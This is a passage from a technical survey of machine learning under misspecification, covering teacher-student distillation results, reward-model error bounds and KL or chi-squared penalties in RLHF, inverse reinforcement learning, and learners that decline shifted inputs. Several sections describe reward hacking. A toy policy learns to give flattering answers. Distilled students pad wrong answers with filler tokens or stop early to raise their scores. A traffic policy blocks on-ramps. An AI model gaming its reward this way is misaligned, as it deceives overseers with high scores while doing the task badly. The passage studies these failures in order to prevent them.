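On-policy training helps only if the teacher's scores favour responses that earn the student more reward. In another of their examples, a response has a style $x$ and a quality $y$, and it is correct if $y\ge0$. The teacher's responses are normally distributed around $(-2,2)$ with unit variance. A student that must keep its average style at 0 but can choose its average quality will match the teacher's average quality of 2, and is right 97.7% of the time. If the student's average quality must equal its average style, it gets closest to the teacher at $(0,0)$, where it is right only half the time. Raising both averages would make it right much more often, but would move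 it further from the teacher. Off-policy training has the same problem here, because the divergence between these distributions is the same in both directions.

However, a student can differ greatly from its teacher without losing much reward. Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. Their distributions of response length alone were 30% apart in total variation, but their accuracy on competition mathematics differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

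### Off-policy training after careful tuning

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared the methods when the student can represent each teacher. They used reinforcement learning to train specialist copies of each of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then distilled three specialists at a time back into the model they were copied from. One set of three covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered three tasks in which an agent acts over many turns.

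When each was tuned separately, two off-policy methods, an on-policy method and a hybrid recovered similar shares of the specialists' gains, differing by at most 4.6 percentage points for any model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy training took 15 to 23 times as much computing time as off-policy training on hard labels, not counting the time needed to generate the teacher's texts once.

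Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation. They tuned the learning rate of each method separately and gave the off-policy student only teacher texts with correct results:

| Task | Teacher and student size (billions of parameters) | Published on-policy advantage (points) | Advantage in the rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions | 3 and 3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
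| School mathematics | 7 and 2 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Simulated household tasks | 7 and 3 | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Competition mathematics with a code tool | 8 and 4 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The reruns suggest that weak baselines explain much of the published advantage, even when the student is smaller than its teacher. But keeping only correct texts gives the student information about the reward, so the student is no longer purely imitating the teacher. Three of the reruns also used the reported benchmarks for tuning.

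### Larger teachers

To test the effect of a capacity gap, Xie and colleagues kept a student with 1.7 billion parameters and replaced its specialist teachers with specialists of 8 billion. The table shows how much of the teachers' gain the student recovered, and how its average score on other tasks changed, in points:

| Training and teacher size | Gain recovered, mixed tasks | Gain recovered, agent tasks | Other tasks, after mixed training | Other tasks, after agent training |
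|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy (hard labels), 1.7 billion | 94.7% | 98.3% | −6.3 | −5.4 |
| On-policy, 1.7 billion | 96.9% | 96.8% | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| Off-policy (hard labels), 8 billion | 92.5% | 99.3% | −9.2 | −14.8 |
| On-policy, 8 billion | 77.4% | 73.3% | −2.3 | −3.3 |

Contrary to the prediction, with larger teachers, off-policy training recovered far more of the gain on the tasks the teachers specialised in. On other tasks, the on-policy student's advantage grew with the gap, as predicted. The on-policy student may have changed less, and therefore learned and forgotten less.

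The teacher's size matters, but teachers of the same size can also give different results. Zhang, Gai and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. One teacher raised the student's accuracy on competition mathematics from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the other raised it only to 27.1%. The better teacher's scores also agreed more closely with correctness, as their theory requires, but two teachers are too few to test the theory well.

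### Hard labels, soft labels and mixtures

Soft labels contain more information than hard ones, but Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, found that a mixture of the two works better than soft labels alone. Their main experiments covered seven teacher–student pairs. These are the average accuracies on four reasoning benchmarks for two of them:

| Teacher and student | Hard | Soft | Fixed mixture | Best adaptive method |
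|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 and 1 billion parameters | 16.4% | 23.3% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen, 7 and 3 billion parameters | 52.5% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 55.2% |

The mixture fitted the teacher less well on text the teacher wrote, but its fit worsened less on text the student wrote. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "bridges", where the next token must be exactly right, from "gardens", where many tokens would work. Changing a plus to a minus can ruin a derivation, while replacing "excellent" with "great" rarely matters. They argue that hard labels discourage risky alternatives at bridges and soft labels preserve variety in gardens.

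Misspecification alone cannot explain the benefit of a fixed mixture. If the teacher samples the hard labels from its own probabilities, the hard and soft losses have the same average, apart from a constant that does not depend on the student. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training on hard labels, soft labels or any fixed mixture of them would give the same best student, however small it is. The benefit must therefore come from limited data or from the course of training.

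For the Qwen pair, the fixed mixture was also 1.4% more accurate on average than on-policy distillation and used about a tenth of the training compute per step. Both methods used the same settings, which may have disadvantaged on-policy distillation. Xie and colleagues found that the best learning rate for on-policy training was lower than that for off-policy training on hard labels, for every model and set of tasks.

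### Scoring texts that the teacher would not write

On-policy distillation trains the student on the kind of text it will produce, but it creates a mismatch for the teacher, which has to score text from a weaker model. That text may contain mistakes that were rare in the teacher's training data. The teacher's probabilities may be unreliable on such text, just as a regression may be unreliable outside the range of its data. DAgger avoids this problem by assuming that the expert gives good advice in every state.

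Suppose a student model writes early in a solution that $7\times8=54$. The teacher may then give high probability to steps that follow from 54, since most texts are consistent. Imitating those steps brings the student closer to the teacher but does not correct the answer. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that when the student's text already contained an error, on-policy distillation reduced the divergence from the teacher without making the student more accurate.

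Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, argue that scores become less reliable later in a text, as the student drifts away from what the teacher would write. They tested whether a student needs those scores at all by training only on the beginning of each text, up to a fixed share of the maximum length. The figures are average accuracies on competition mathematics, with training time in brackets:

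| Part of the maximum length used | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.8% (29.7 hours) | 73.0% (39.6 hours) |
| First 25% | 55.0% (10.2 hours) | 73.9% (10.4 hours) |
| First 10% | 53.3% (5.3 hours) | 74.1% (5.2 hours) |

Late scores therefore added little, but they were not necessarily wrong. They could have repeated what the student had already learned from earlier tokens. Every student and teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how reliability depends on the difference in capacity between them.

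Zhang, Chai and colleagues also calculate how unreliable scores could accumulate if the update for each token adds up all later scores. They assume that the noise at position $k$ has standard deviation $\delta k$. The mean squared error at the first token of a text of length $H$ is then

$$\delta^2\sum_{k=1}^{H}k^2\approx\frac{\delta^2H^3}{3},$$

so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. This cubic growth is a consequence of the assumed noise, not a measurement, and it does not apply to updates that use only each token's own score.

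The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning should be read with the same caution. Zhang, Gai and colleagues correctly cite it as a bound, and they saw no sign of compounding errors when the student could represent its teacher. None of these studies measured quadratic growth or varied text length and student size together. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with larger teachers, off-policy training recovered more of the gain on the multi-turn agent tasks than on the mixed ones. This does not support the prediction about length, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

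### When a stronger teacher gives a worse student

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, whose accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition stayed near 2%. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of extra training.

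To explain the reversal, they averaged each teacher's scores over each student text, then subtracted the mean for incorrect texts from the mean for correct ones. For the strongest teacher, the difference stayed negative, meaning that it scored incorrect texts higher on average. For the best teacher, the difference started negative but became positive during training. A teacher's usefulness thus depends on what the student currently writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in off-policy training, where small students can learn better from the shorter reasoning of smaller teachers.

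The objective can also reward changes in length unrelated to correctness. If a wrong solution of 100 tokens has a total score of −20, its average is −0.2 per token. Adding 900 filler tokens with a score of zero raises the average to −0.02. A student can also stop after a safe opening sentence, before the steps where its scores would fall. Wang, Wang and colleagues observed both behaviours and prevented them by limiting extreme scores.

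Even successful on-policy distillation mainly made the student more likely to find answers it could already produce. Distilled students did better than the original model with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the gap narrowed as attempts increased. This fits a guarantee by Zhang, Gai and colleagues that depends on how much probability the student's starting model assigns to good responses.

### Capacity, optimisation or too little data

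A student may fall short of its teacher because it cannot represent the teacher, because training did not find the best student, or because it was trained on too few texts. Using the same architecture for both models rules out the first cause. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the student with the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, which was the same size as the student, and did not limit extreme scores, the student eventually wrote only very short, useless responses. Lack of capacity cannot explain this result.

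Separate tuning helps to identify optimisation failures. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, changing only the learning rate shifted an off-policy student's validation score by up to 11.3 points, a difference larger than three of the four published advantages they re-examined.

With the larger teachers, off-policy training recovered 99.3% of the gain on agent tasks, while on-policy training of the same student recovered only 73.3%. The student clearly had enough capacity to do well on those tasks, so the on-policy shortfall must come from the objective, the teacher's scores or the optimisation. The student may still be unable to represent all of the teacher's behaviour.

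Zhang, Gai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that misspecification matters. Their off-policy students fell well short when the supervision came from outside the students' model class. But they used the same training settings for both kinds of supervision, and one of the tasks had only about 7,500 training problems, so poor tuning or too little data could explain part of the shortfall. They also did not try on-policy training with the outside teachers, so the experiment does not show whether it would have helped.

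A cleaner test would add teacher texts until the student stopped improving, tuning separately at each size, and then repeat this with larger students. If only larger students narrowed the remaining gap, limited capacity would be the likely cause.

### When the teacher itself is misspecified

A student can also imitate its teacher well and still do badly because the teacher is wrong. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this with small two-layer networks instead of language models. The true function $t_0$ depends on a factor in the input that the teacher $t$ ignores. The student $s$ learns only from the teacher's outputs. Its imitation error is $E_{ts}=\tfrac12\mathbb E[(t-s)^2]$ and its true error is $E_{t_0s}=\tfrac12\mathbb E[(t_0-s)^2]$. Expanding the squares gives

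$$E_{t_0s}-E_{ts}=\tfrac12\mathbb E[(t_0-t)^2]+\mathbb E[(t_0-t)(t-s)].$$

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's.

Hara and Hino prove that making the missing factor more important increases the true error but leaves the whole course of training, including the imitation error, unchanged, because the teacher's outputs do not depend on that factor. In their most complex example, the true error ended up about 0.27 above the imitation error. Larger students imitated the teacher better, but this gap hardly changed.

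They contrast this with earlier models in which the teacher's errors were random. A student could average out those errors and become more accurate than its teacher, but it cannot recover a factor the teacher always omits. Detecting this failure requires labels from another source, such as checked answers to mathematics problems. If the student agrees with the teacher but not with those labels, it needs a better teacher, and making the student larger would not help much.

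## Policies optimised against a learned reward

An expert or a teacher shows a learner what to do, whereas a reward model only scores what the learner does. The learner then searches for behaviour that scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare answers written by an existing language model, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Further training then changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

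The reward model is trained on answers from the original model, called the reference policy, but its test distribution consists of answers from the optimised policy. Optimisation selects these answers for high scores, whether or not the scores are accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore treats reward hacking, where a policy scores well but performs badly, as a problem of decision-making under misspecification.

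### A small average error and a large loss

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vague | 0.499 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

On the reference policy's answers, the reward model has an average error of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. The reference policy gets an average true reward of 0.60. A policy optimised for the learned reward always flatters and gets a true reward of 0. Its regret, the shortfall from the best policy's true reward, is 0.8, or 800 times the reward model's average error.

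*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic training distributions still allow high regret. The paper calls this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

A short calculation shows how low the error has to be. Let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest training probability of any action and $\varepsilon$ the average absolute error. The optimised policy goes wrong by overrating the action it chooses or underrating the best one. These two errors together are at most $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, so

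$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

In the example the bound is 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 0.0001. The bound also holds for long trajectories, if $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of any state and action and the regret is a discounted average per step.

A training distribution is therefore safe if it covers every action well enough, given the reward model's average error. The uniform distribution has the highest possible $p_{\min}$, but with $N$ actions the permitted error still shrinks like $1/N$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token answers. Choosing another distribution can't help much, because some answers must be rare under any distribution, like the leaves of the tree in the section on value functions, and a reward model can overrate a rare answer with little effect on its average error.

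The average error also doesn't show whether the reward model's scores are too high or too low, and some mistakes help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the best answer is rare at the start, training can settle on a mediocre one first and take arbitrarily long to find the best. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this delay. The opposite mistake, giving a bad answer a mediocre score, can slow training without causing reward hacking.

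### What staying near the reference policy repairs

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The standard objective is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\text{learned reward}]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\beta\times\text{learned reward}}$, then rescales. A larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. In the example:

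| $\beta$ | Flattering answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 9.8% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Moderate optimisation against a learned reward increases the true reward, but with further optimisation the true reward collapses while the learned reward keeps rising. The right regularisation strength $\beta$ depends on the true reward, which the developer cannot determine from the reward model. Fluri and colleagues prove that regularisation does not in general rule out error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on its training distribution but a policy optimised against it has high regret.

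The KL penalty is weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. A policy that always gives the flattering answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference policy, against 0.7 for one that always gives the clear answer. The $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the density ratio rather than its logarithm and then subtracts 1, is 999 for the first policy and 1 for the second. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that the $\chi^2$ divergence and the correlation between learned and true reward under the reference policy together give a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

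Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation $r$. If a policy raises the learned reward by $s$ standard deviations, it raises the true reward by at least

$$r\,s-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-s^2}$$

standard deviations. The first term is the part of the true reward that the learned reward predicts. The second is the most that the policy can lose on the unpredicted part. In the example, the bound is 0.97 for the clear answer and $-2.99$ for the flattering one, which is exactly what the flattering policy loses. Maximising this bound would therefore avoid the failure.

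But the developer has to know $r$, and estimating it requires true rewards. The correlation also puts no limit on how bad an action can be if the reference policy never takes it, as Liu and colleagues point out.

When a policy acts over many steps, it also matters which distribution the penalty compares. Slightly smaller insulin doses, repeated for long enough, can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range even though each single action looks normal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in general, so they penalise differences in how often the policy visits each state and action. For chatbots that give a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. These are the median true rewards in their experiments, where higher is better:

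| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the traffic task, the policy optimised average speed. Without a penalty, it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the road moved faster. The figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer without access to the true reward would not know which one was best. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties is small.

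The size of rare errors matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the learned reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy. Suppose the chance that an answer from the original policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new policy that gives an answer scoring above a million once in every 100,000 answers raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. It is hardly any more useful, because its other answers are the same as before.

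If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty leads to better policies. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. A bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it does not prevent the failure in the three-answer example, where the overrated answer is also the worst one.

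### Guarantees that assume a small error everywhere

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, relate the reward model's error to regret in the KL-penalised objective. Imagine changing the learned reward gradually into the true one and finding the best policy at each stage. The regret is at most $\beta/2$ times the largest variance of the error under any of these policies. If the error is at most $\zeta$ for every answer, the variance is at most $\zeta^2$ under every policy, and so

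$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\beta\zeta^2}{2}.$$

With $\beta=10$ and $\zeta=0.05$, this is 0.0125, and it involves no density ratio. If the developer knows the error's variance only on the training distribution, the bound must multiply that variance by the largest density ratio of these policies. In the three-answer example, the resulting bound is 0.07 at $\beta=10$, where the actual regret is 0.013, and 24 at $\beta=50$, where the actual regret is 0.90.

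Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a guarantee for a learner that keeps observing noisy true rewards for its own choices. Some member of its finite class $\mathcal F$ must be within $\zeta$ of the true reward everywhere. After $T$ rounds, its total regret is of order

$$\beta\big(d\,\log(|\mathcal F|T/\delta)+T\zeta^2\big),$$

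where $d$ measures how many different choices it takes to pin down a function in the class. The average regret therefore tends to order $\beta\zeta^2$. For tasks with $H$ steps the corresponding term is $\beta H^3\zeta^2$, and $\zeta$ then has to bound the error in approximating backups. With $\beta=10$, $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.05$, this is 25, more than the largest possible total reward of 10. It falls to 1 only at $\zeta=0.01$.

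The pointwise premise seems unrealistic for reward models that score free text. In the three-answer example, $\zeta$ is 1, so these guarantees are vacuous even though the average error is 0.001. Sampling from the reference policy cannot confirm the premise either, because 1,000 samples have a 37% chance of containing no flattering answer. Laidlaw and colleagues reject uniform error bounds because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Hong and colleagues list weaker, policy-dependent conditions and heavy-tailed errors as open problems. The premise is more plausible when the policy can choose only among a few well-tested actions.

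The variance argument requires accuracy only on the answers that optimised policies would give, and a developer can collect labels for those answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which draws each answer in proportion to the highest probability that any policy optimised for a reward close to the current one would give it.

They analyse a case with one good answer and many bad ones that the reward model overrates, where labelling an answer corrects the reward for that answer only. If 100 bad answers have a total probability of 0.001, even 71,000 labels on the reference policy's answers would probably leave some uncorrected, and strong enough optimisation would concentrate the policy on those. About 1,500 labels on envelope samples would correct all 100 with 95% probability. Both cases would need fewer labels if the reward model generalised from one flattering answer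 to another. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to the current one, and they acknowledge that one typically cannot verify this. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but samples from the reference policy did not.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes reusing old comparisons instead of collecting new ones, with importance weights updated as the policy changes. The usual limits of reweighting apply. For example, a policy that always flattered would give each flattering example a weight of 1,000.

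### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A learned reward can also be wrong because the learner misinterprets its data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, which requires a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The usual models assume that people behave optimally, or optimally with some noise. Boltzmann rationality, for example, makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{bQ^\star}$, where $Q^\star$ is the action's optimal value and a larger $b$ means less noise.

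In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which mistakes in such a model are harmless when data are unlimited. A wrong $b$ only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of all policies stays correct. If people's noise has a different form, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers a reward with the right optimal policies, provided that people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This guarantee does not hold for a learner that assumes perfect optimality.

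A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose a person can go to work directly, which is worth 0, or stop at a café on the way, which is worth 1. The person discounts by 0.99 per step, but the learner assumes 0.98. From how often the person takes each route, the learner can infer only that the café route is worth 1 more. The true reward fits these data, but so does a reward of 197 for reaching the café and $-200$ for the walk from there to work, because $197-0.98\times200=1$. If the learner infers this second reward, a policy optimised for it with the person's real discount factor would skip the café, because the café route would be worth $197-0.99\times200=-1$.

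Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. They had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking. In any environment where actions matter, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which is typical of unrelated rewards.

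The same holds for errors about the environment. Suppose a robot that tries to move right on a slippery floor goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of $-1$ for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Observing the robot on the slippery floor therefore cannot show which reward it has, but on a dry floor, where it always goes straight, the two rewards would lead it in opposite directions.

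These are worst cases that depend on extreme rewards. In the café example, the harmful reward consists of two huge amounts that almost cancel, and a smaller error in the discount factor would require even larger amounts. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would probably choose the true reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among them.

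Other errors can occur without such extreme rewards. People may approve of a step because of what it leads to, and the learner may mistake this approval for the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a three-state example in which the inferred reward then equals the optimal value function, up to a constant. One state gives a reward of $-1$ per step but leads to a reward of $M$. With $M=10$ and a 10% chance per step of reaching the negative-reward state, the best policy earns 0.75 per step on average. A policy optimised for the inferred reward stays in the negative-reward state forever, because people rated that state highly, and earns $-1$ per step.

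Better models of behaviour seem to make the inferred reward more accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments with a range of models from behavioural psychology, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and less misspecified models reduced those errors.

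## Rejecting a shifted test set or stopping before an error

All the learners so far had to give an answer for every input or act in every state, and many of the negative results depend on this requirement. If the training data contain no patients over eighty, any prediction for them may be wrong, but a learner that can decline need not make one. A learner that always declines never errs, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often the learner declines.

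### Declining single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, defined PQ learning, named after a training distribution $P$ and a test distribution $Q$. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. With high probability, two conditions must hold for a chosen $\varepsilon$, which in this section is a target and not an approximation error:

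- **Soundness:** $h$ misclassifies at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs, counting only those in $S$.
- **Completeness:** at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the training distribution fall outside $S$.

Completeness refers to the training distribution because no learner can promise to classify most test inputs if they look nothing like the training data.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the model class contains the true function:

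1. Fit a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Find a member $c$ of the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input where $c$ and $h$ differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true function also agrees with $h$ on the training data, so it is always a candidate for $c$. So when the search stops, the inputs that $h$ still classifies but gets wrong make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all test inputs. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The rule never rejects a training example, and because it consists of so few classifiers, it rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution.

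For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n$ examples of each kind, the rejection rate is of order $d/(n\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. Balancing the two rates gives $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. For intervals on a line, with $d=2$ and 10,000 examples of each kind, both rates are guaranteed to be at most about 7.6% for a given test set, at 95% confidence. Halving this bound takes roughly four times the data, compared with twice the data when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

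The test inputs matter because a gap in the training data that is harmless under the training distribution can contain many test inputs. Suppose the true function is 1 on an unknown interval and 0 elsewhere, and all training labels are 0. The interval then lies in some gap between neighbouring training points. Instead of rejecting every gap, which would be wasteful, a learner can reject only gaps with more than $k$ test inputs and predict 0 elsewhere. It then makes at most $k$ errors on the test set.

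This also works against an adversary who finds one misclassified picture and submits thousands of near-copies. Goldwasser and colleagues tried such an attack on a classifier of handwritten letters. SelectiveNet, which learns what to reject from training data alone, misclassified all the adversarial pictures. A simplified version of their own method, which trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, had low error and rejected few ordinary letters.

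### A square root from misspecification

The guarantee weakens if the class does not contain the true function. Suppose some member of the class has an error rate of at most $\eta$ under both distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that its test error and training rejection rate are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, and that Rejectron comes close to this limit. At $\eta=0.0001$ the limit is 0.0035, or 35 times $\eta$.

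A small example shows where the square root comes from. Ten rare conditions each account for 1% of training patients, and the test hospital treats only these ten, equally often. The correct label is 0 for all ten in training, but 1 for one of them in the test hospital, and the learner doesn't know which one. The class contains a model that predicts 1 for only that condition and has an error rate of 1% in training and zero in the test hospital.

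If the learner rejects a share $r$ of the ten conditions, it rejects $0.1r$ of training patients. Its best choice for the remaining conditions is to predict 0, which gives an average test error of $0.1(1-r)$. The rejection rate and the test error sum to 0.1 for any $r$, so one of them is at least 0.05, although the best model never errs on more than 1% of patients.

### Declining the whole test set

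PQ learning can be slow because Rejectron has to find a best-fitting classifier in every round. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by having the learner either reject the test set as a whole or accept it and return a classifier for every input. Soundness means that if the learner accepts, the test error is at most $\varepsilon$. Completeness means that it accepts if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. Both must hold with high probability for any test distribution.

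One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. For example, a learner might fit a straight line under squared error when the truth is also a line and training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$. The squared gap between two lines is a quadratic in the input, so its average depends only on the mean and mean square of the inputs. If these match in training and test, any line close to the truth in training is equally close in the test. The learner would reject test inputs with density $2x$, because their mean is $2/3$ instead of $1/2$. It would accept test inputs split equally between 0.211 and 0.789, which match both averages, even though the test-to-training density ratio is infinite.

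For classifiers, the method fits a polynomial and uses its sign as the prediction. It works when every classifier in the class has low-degree polynomials that closely bound it from above and below. Halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, and small decision trees meet this condition for suitable training distributions.

For some classes, certifying a classifier takes much longer than learning one. A monotone function of $k$ yes-or-no inputs never switches from 1 to 0 when an input switches from no to yes. For uniform training inputs and a fixed accuracy, known algorithms learn such functions in time of order $2^{\sqrt k}$, up to logarithms in the exponent, but Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that testable learning, which includes certification, takes time $2^{\Omega(k)}$. At $k=100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, learning takes about a thousand steps and testable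 learning takes about $10^{30}$.

Completeness does not cover small shifts, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that the early algorithms could reject a test set after a minuscule shift. The paper defines a tolerant learner, which must also accept test sets with small shifts, and shows that any PQ learner provides one. The tolerant learner counts the test inputs outside $S$ and rejects the test set only if there are too many.

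*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse when the training distribution may be arbitrary. When a testable learner rejects, its decision distinguishes the test inputs from the training inputs, at least weakly. The reduction amplifies this signal to divide the inputs into three kinds of region. In the first, the testable learner accepts, so its classifier is reliable. The second contains almost only test inputs, and the new learner declines to classify them. The third contains almost only training inputs, so errors there hardly affect the test error.

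Because of this equivalence, known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to testable learning. An efficient testable learner for halfspaces that works for every training distribution would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning logical formulas in disjunctive normal form. A learner avoids this obstacle if it can query the labels of inputs of its choice before seeing the test set, and Klivans, Patel and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces in this setting.

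### Three times the best error

For a misspecified class, the usual soundness condition allows a test error of

$$\lambda+\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda$ is again the joint error of the best single model on both distributions. Without a shift, $\lambda$ is twice the best error, so the guarantee is three times the best error, whereas ordinary agnostic learning achieves a factor of one.

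Stavropoulos removes the middle term with the quantity $e(h)$ from the section on distances between distributions, called the shift multiaccuracy error:

$$e(h)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[P_{\text{test}}(h\ne f)-\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f)\big].$$

As explained there, the test error of $h$ is at most $e(h)+\lambda$. Let $e_0(h)$ be the same quantity as $e(h)$ with training inputs in place of test inputs. Moving from training to test inputs changes the disagreement between $h$ and any $f$ by at most the discrepancy, so

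$$e(h)\le e_0(h)+\text{disc}.$$

A learner can make $e_0(h)$ almost zero using training data alone, so if a tester certifies that the discrepancy is small, the test error is at most about $\lambda$.

The best predictor by this standard may be randomized. Suppose the inputs don't shift, the training labels follow a rule $f^*$ except that a random 10% are flipped, and the class contains both $f^*$ and its opposite. Then $e(f^*)=0.1$. A predictor that follows $f^*$ but flips 10% of its own answers at random has $e(h)=0$, because it disagrees with each member of the class exactly as often as the labels do.

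If the test labels are like the training labels, the random predictor has an error of 18%, compared with 10% for $f^*$, but it hedges against other labels. If every test label were the opposite of $f^*$, the joint error would be 0.9, and the random predictor would err on 90% of inputs while $f^*$ would err on all of them. Stavropoulos proves that $e(h)$ is exactly the largest amount by which the test error of $h$ can exceed the joint error, over all possible test labels.

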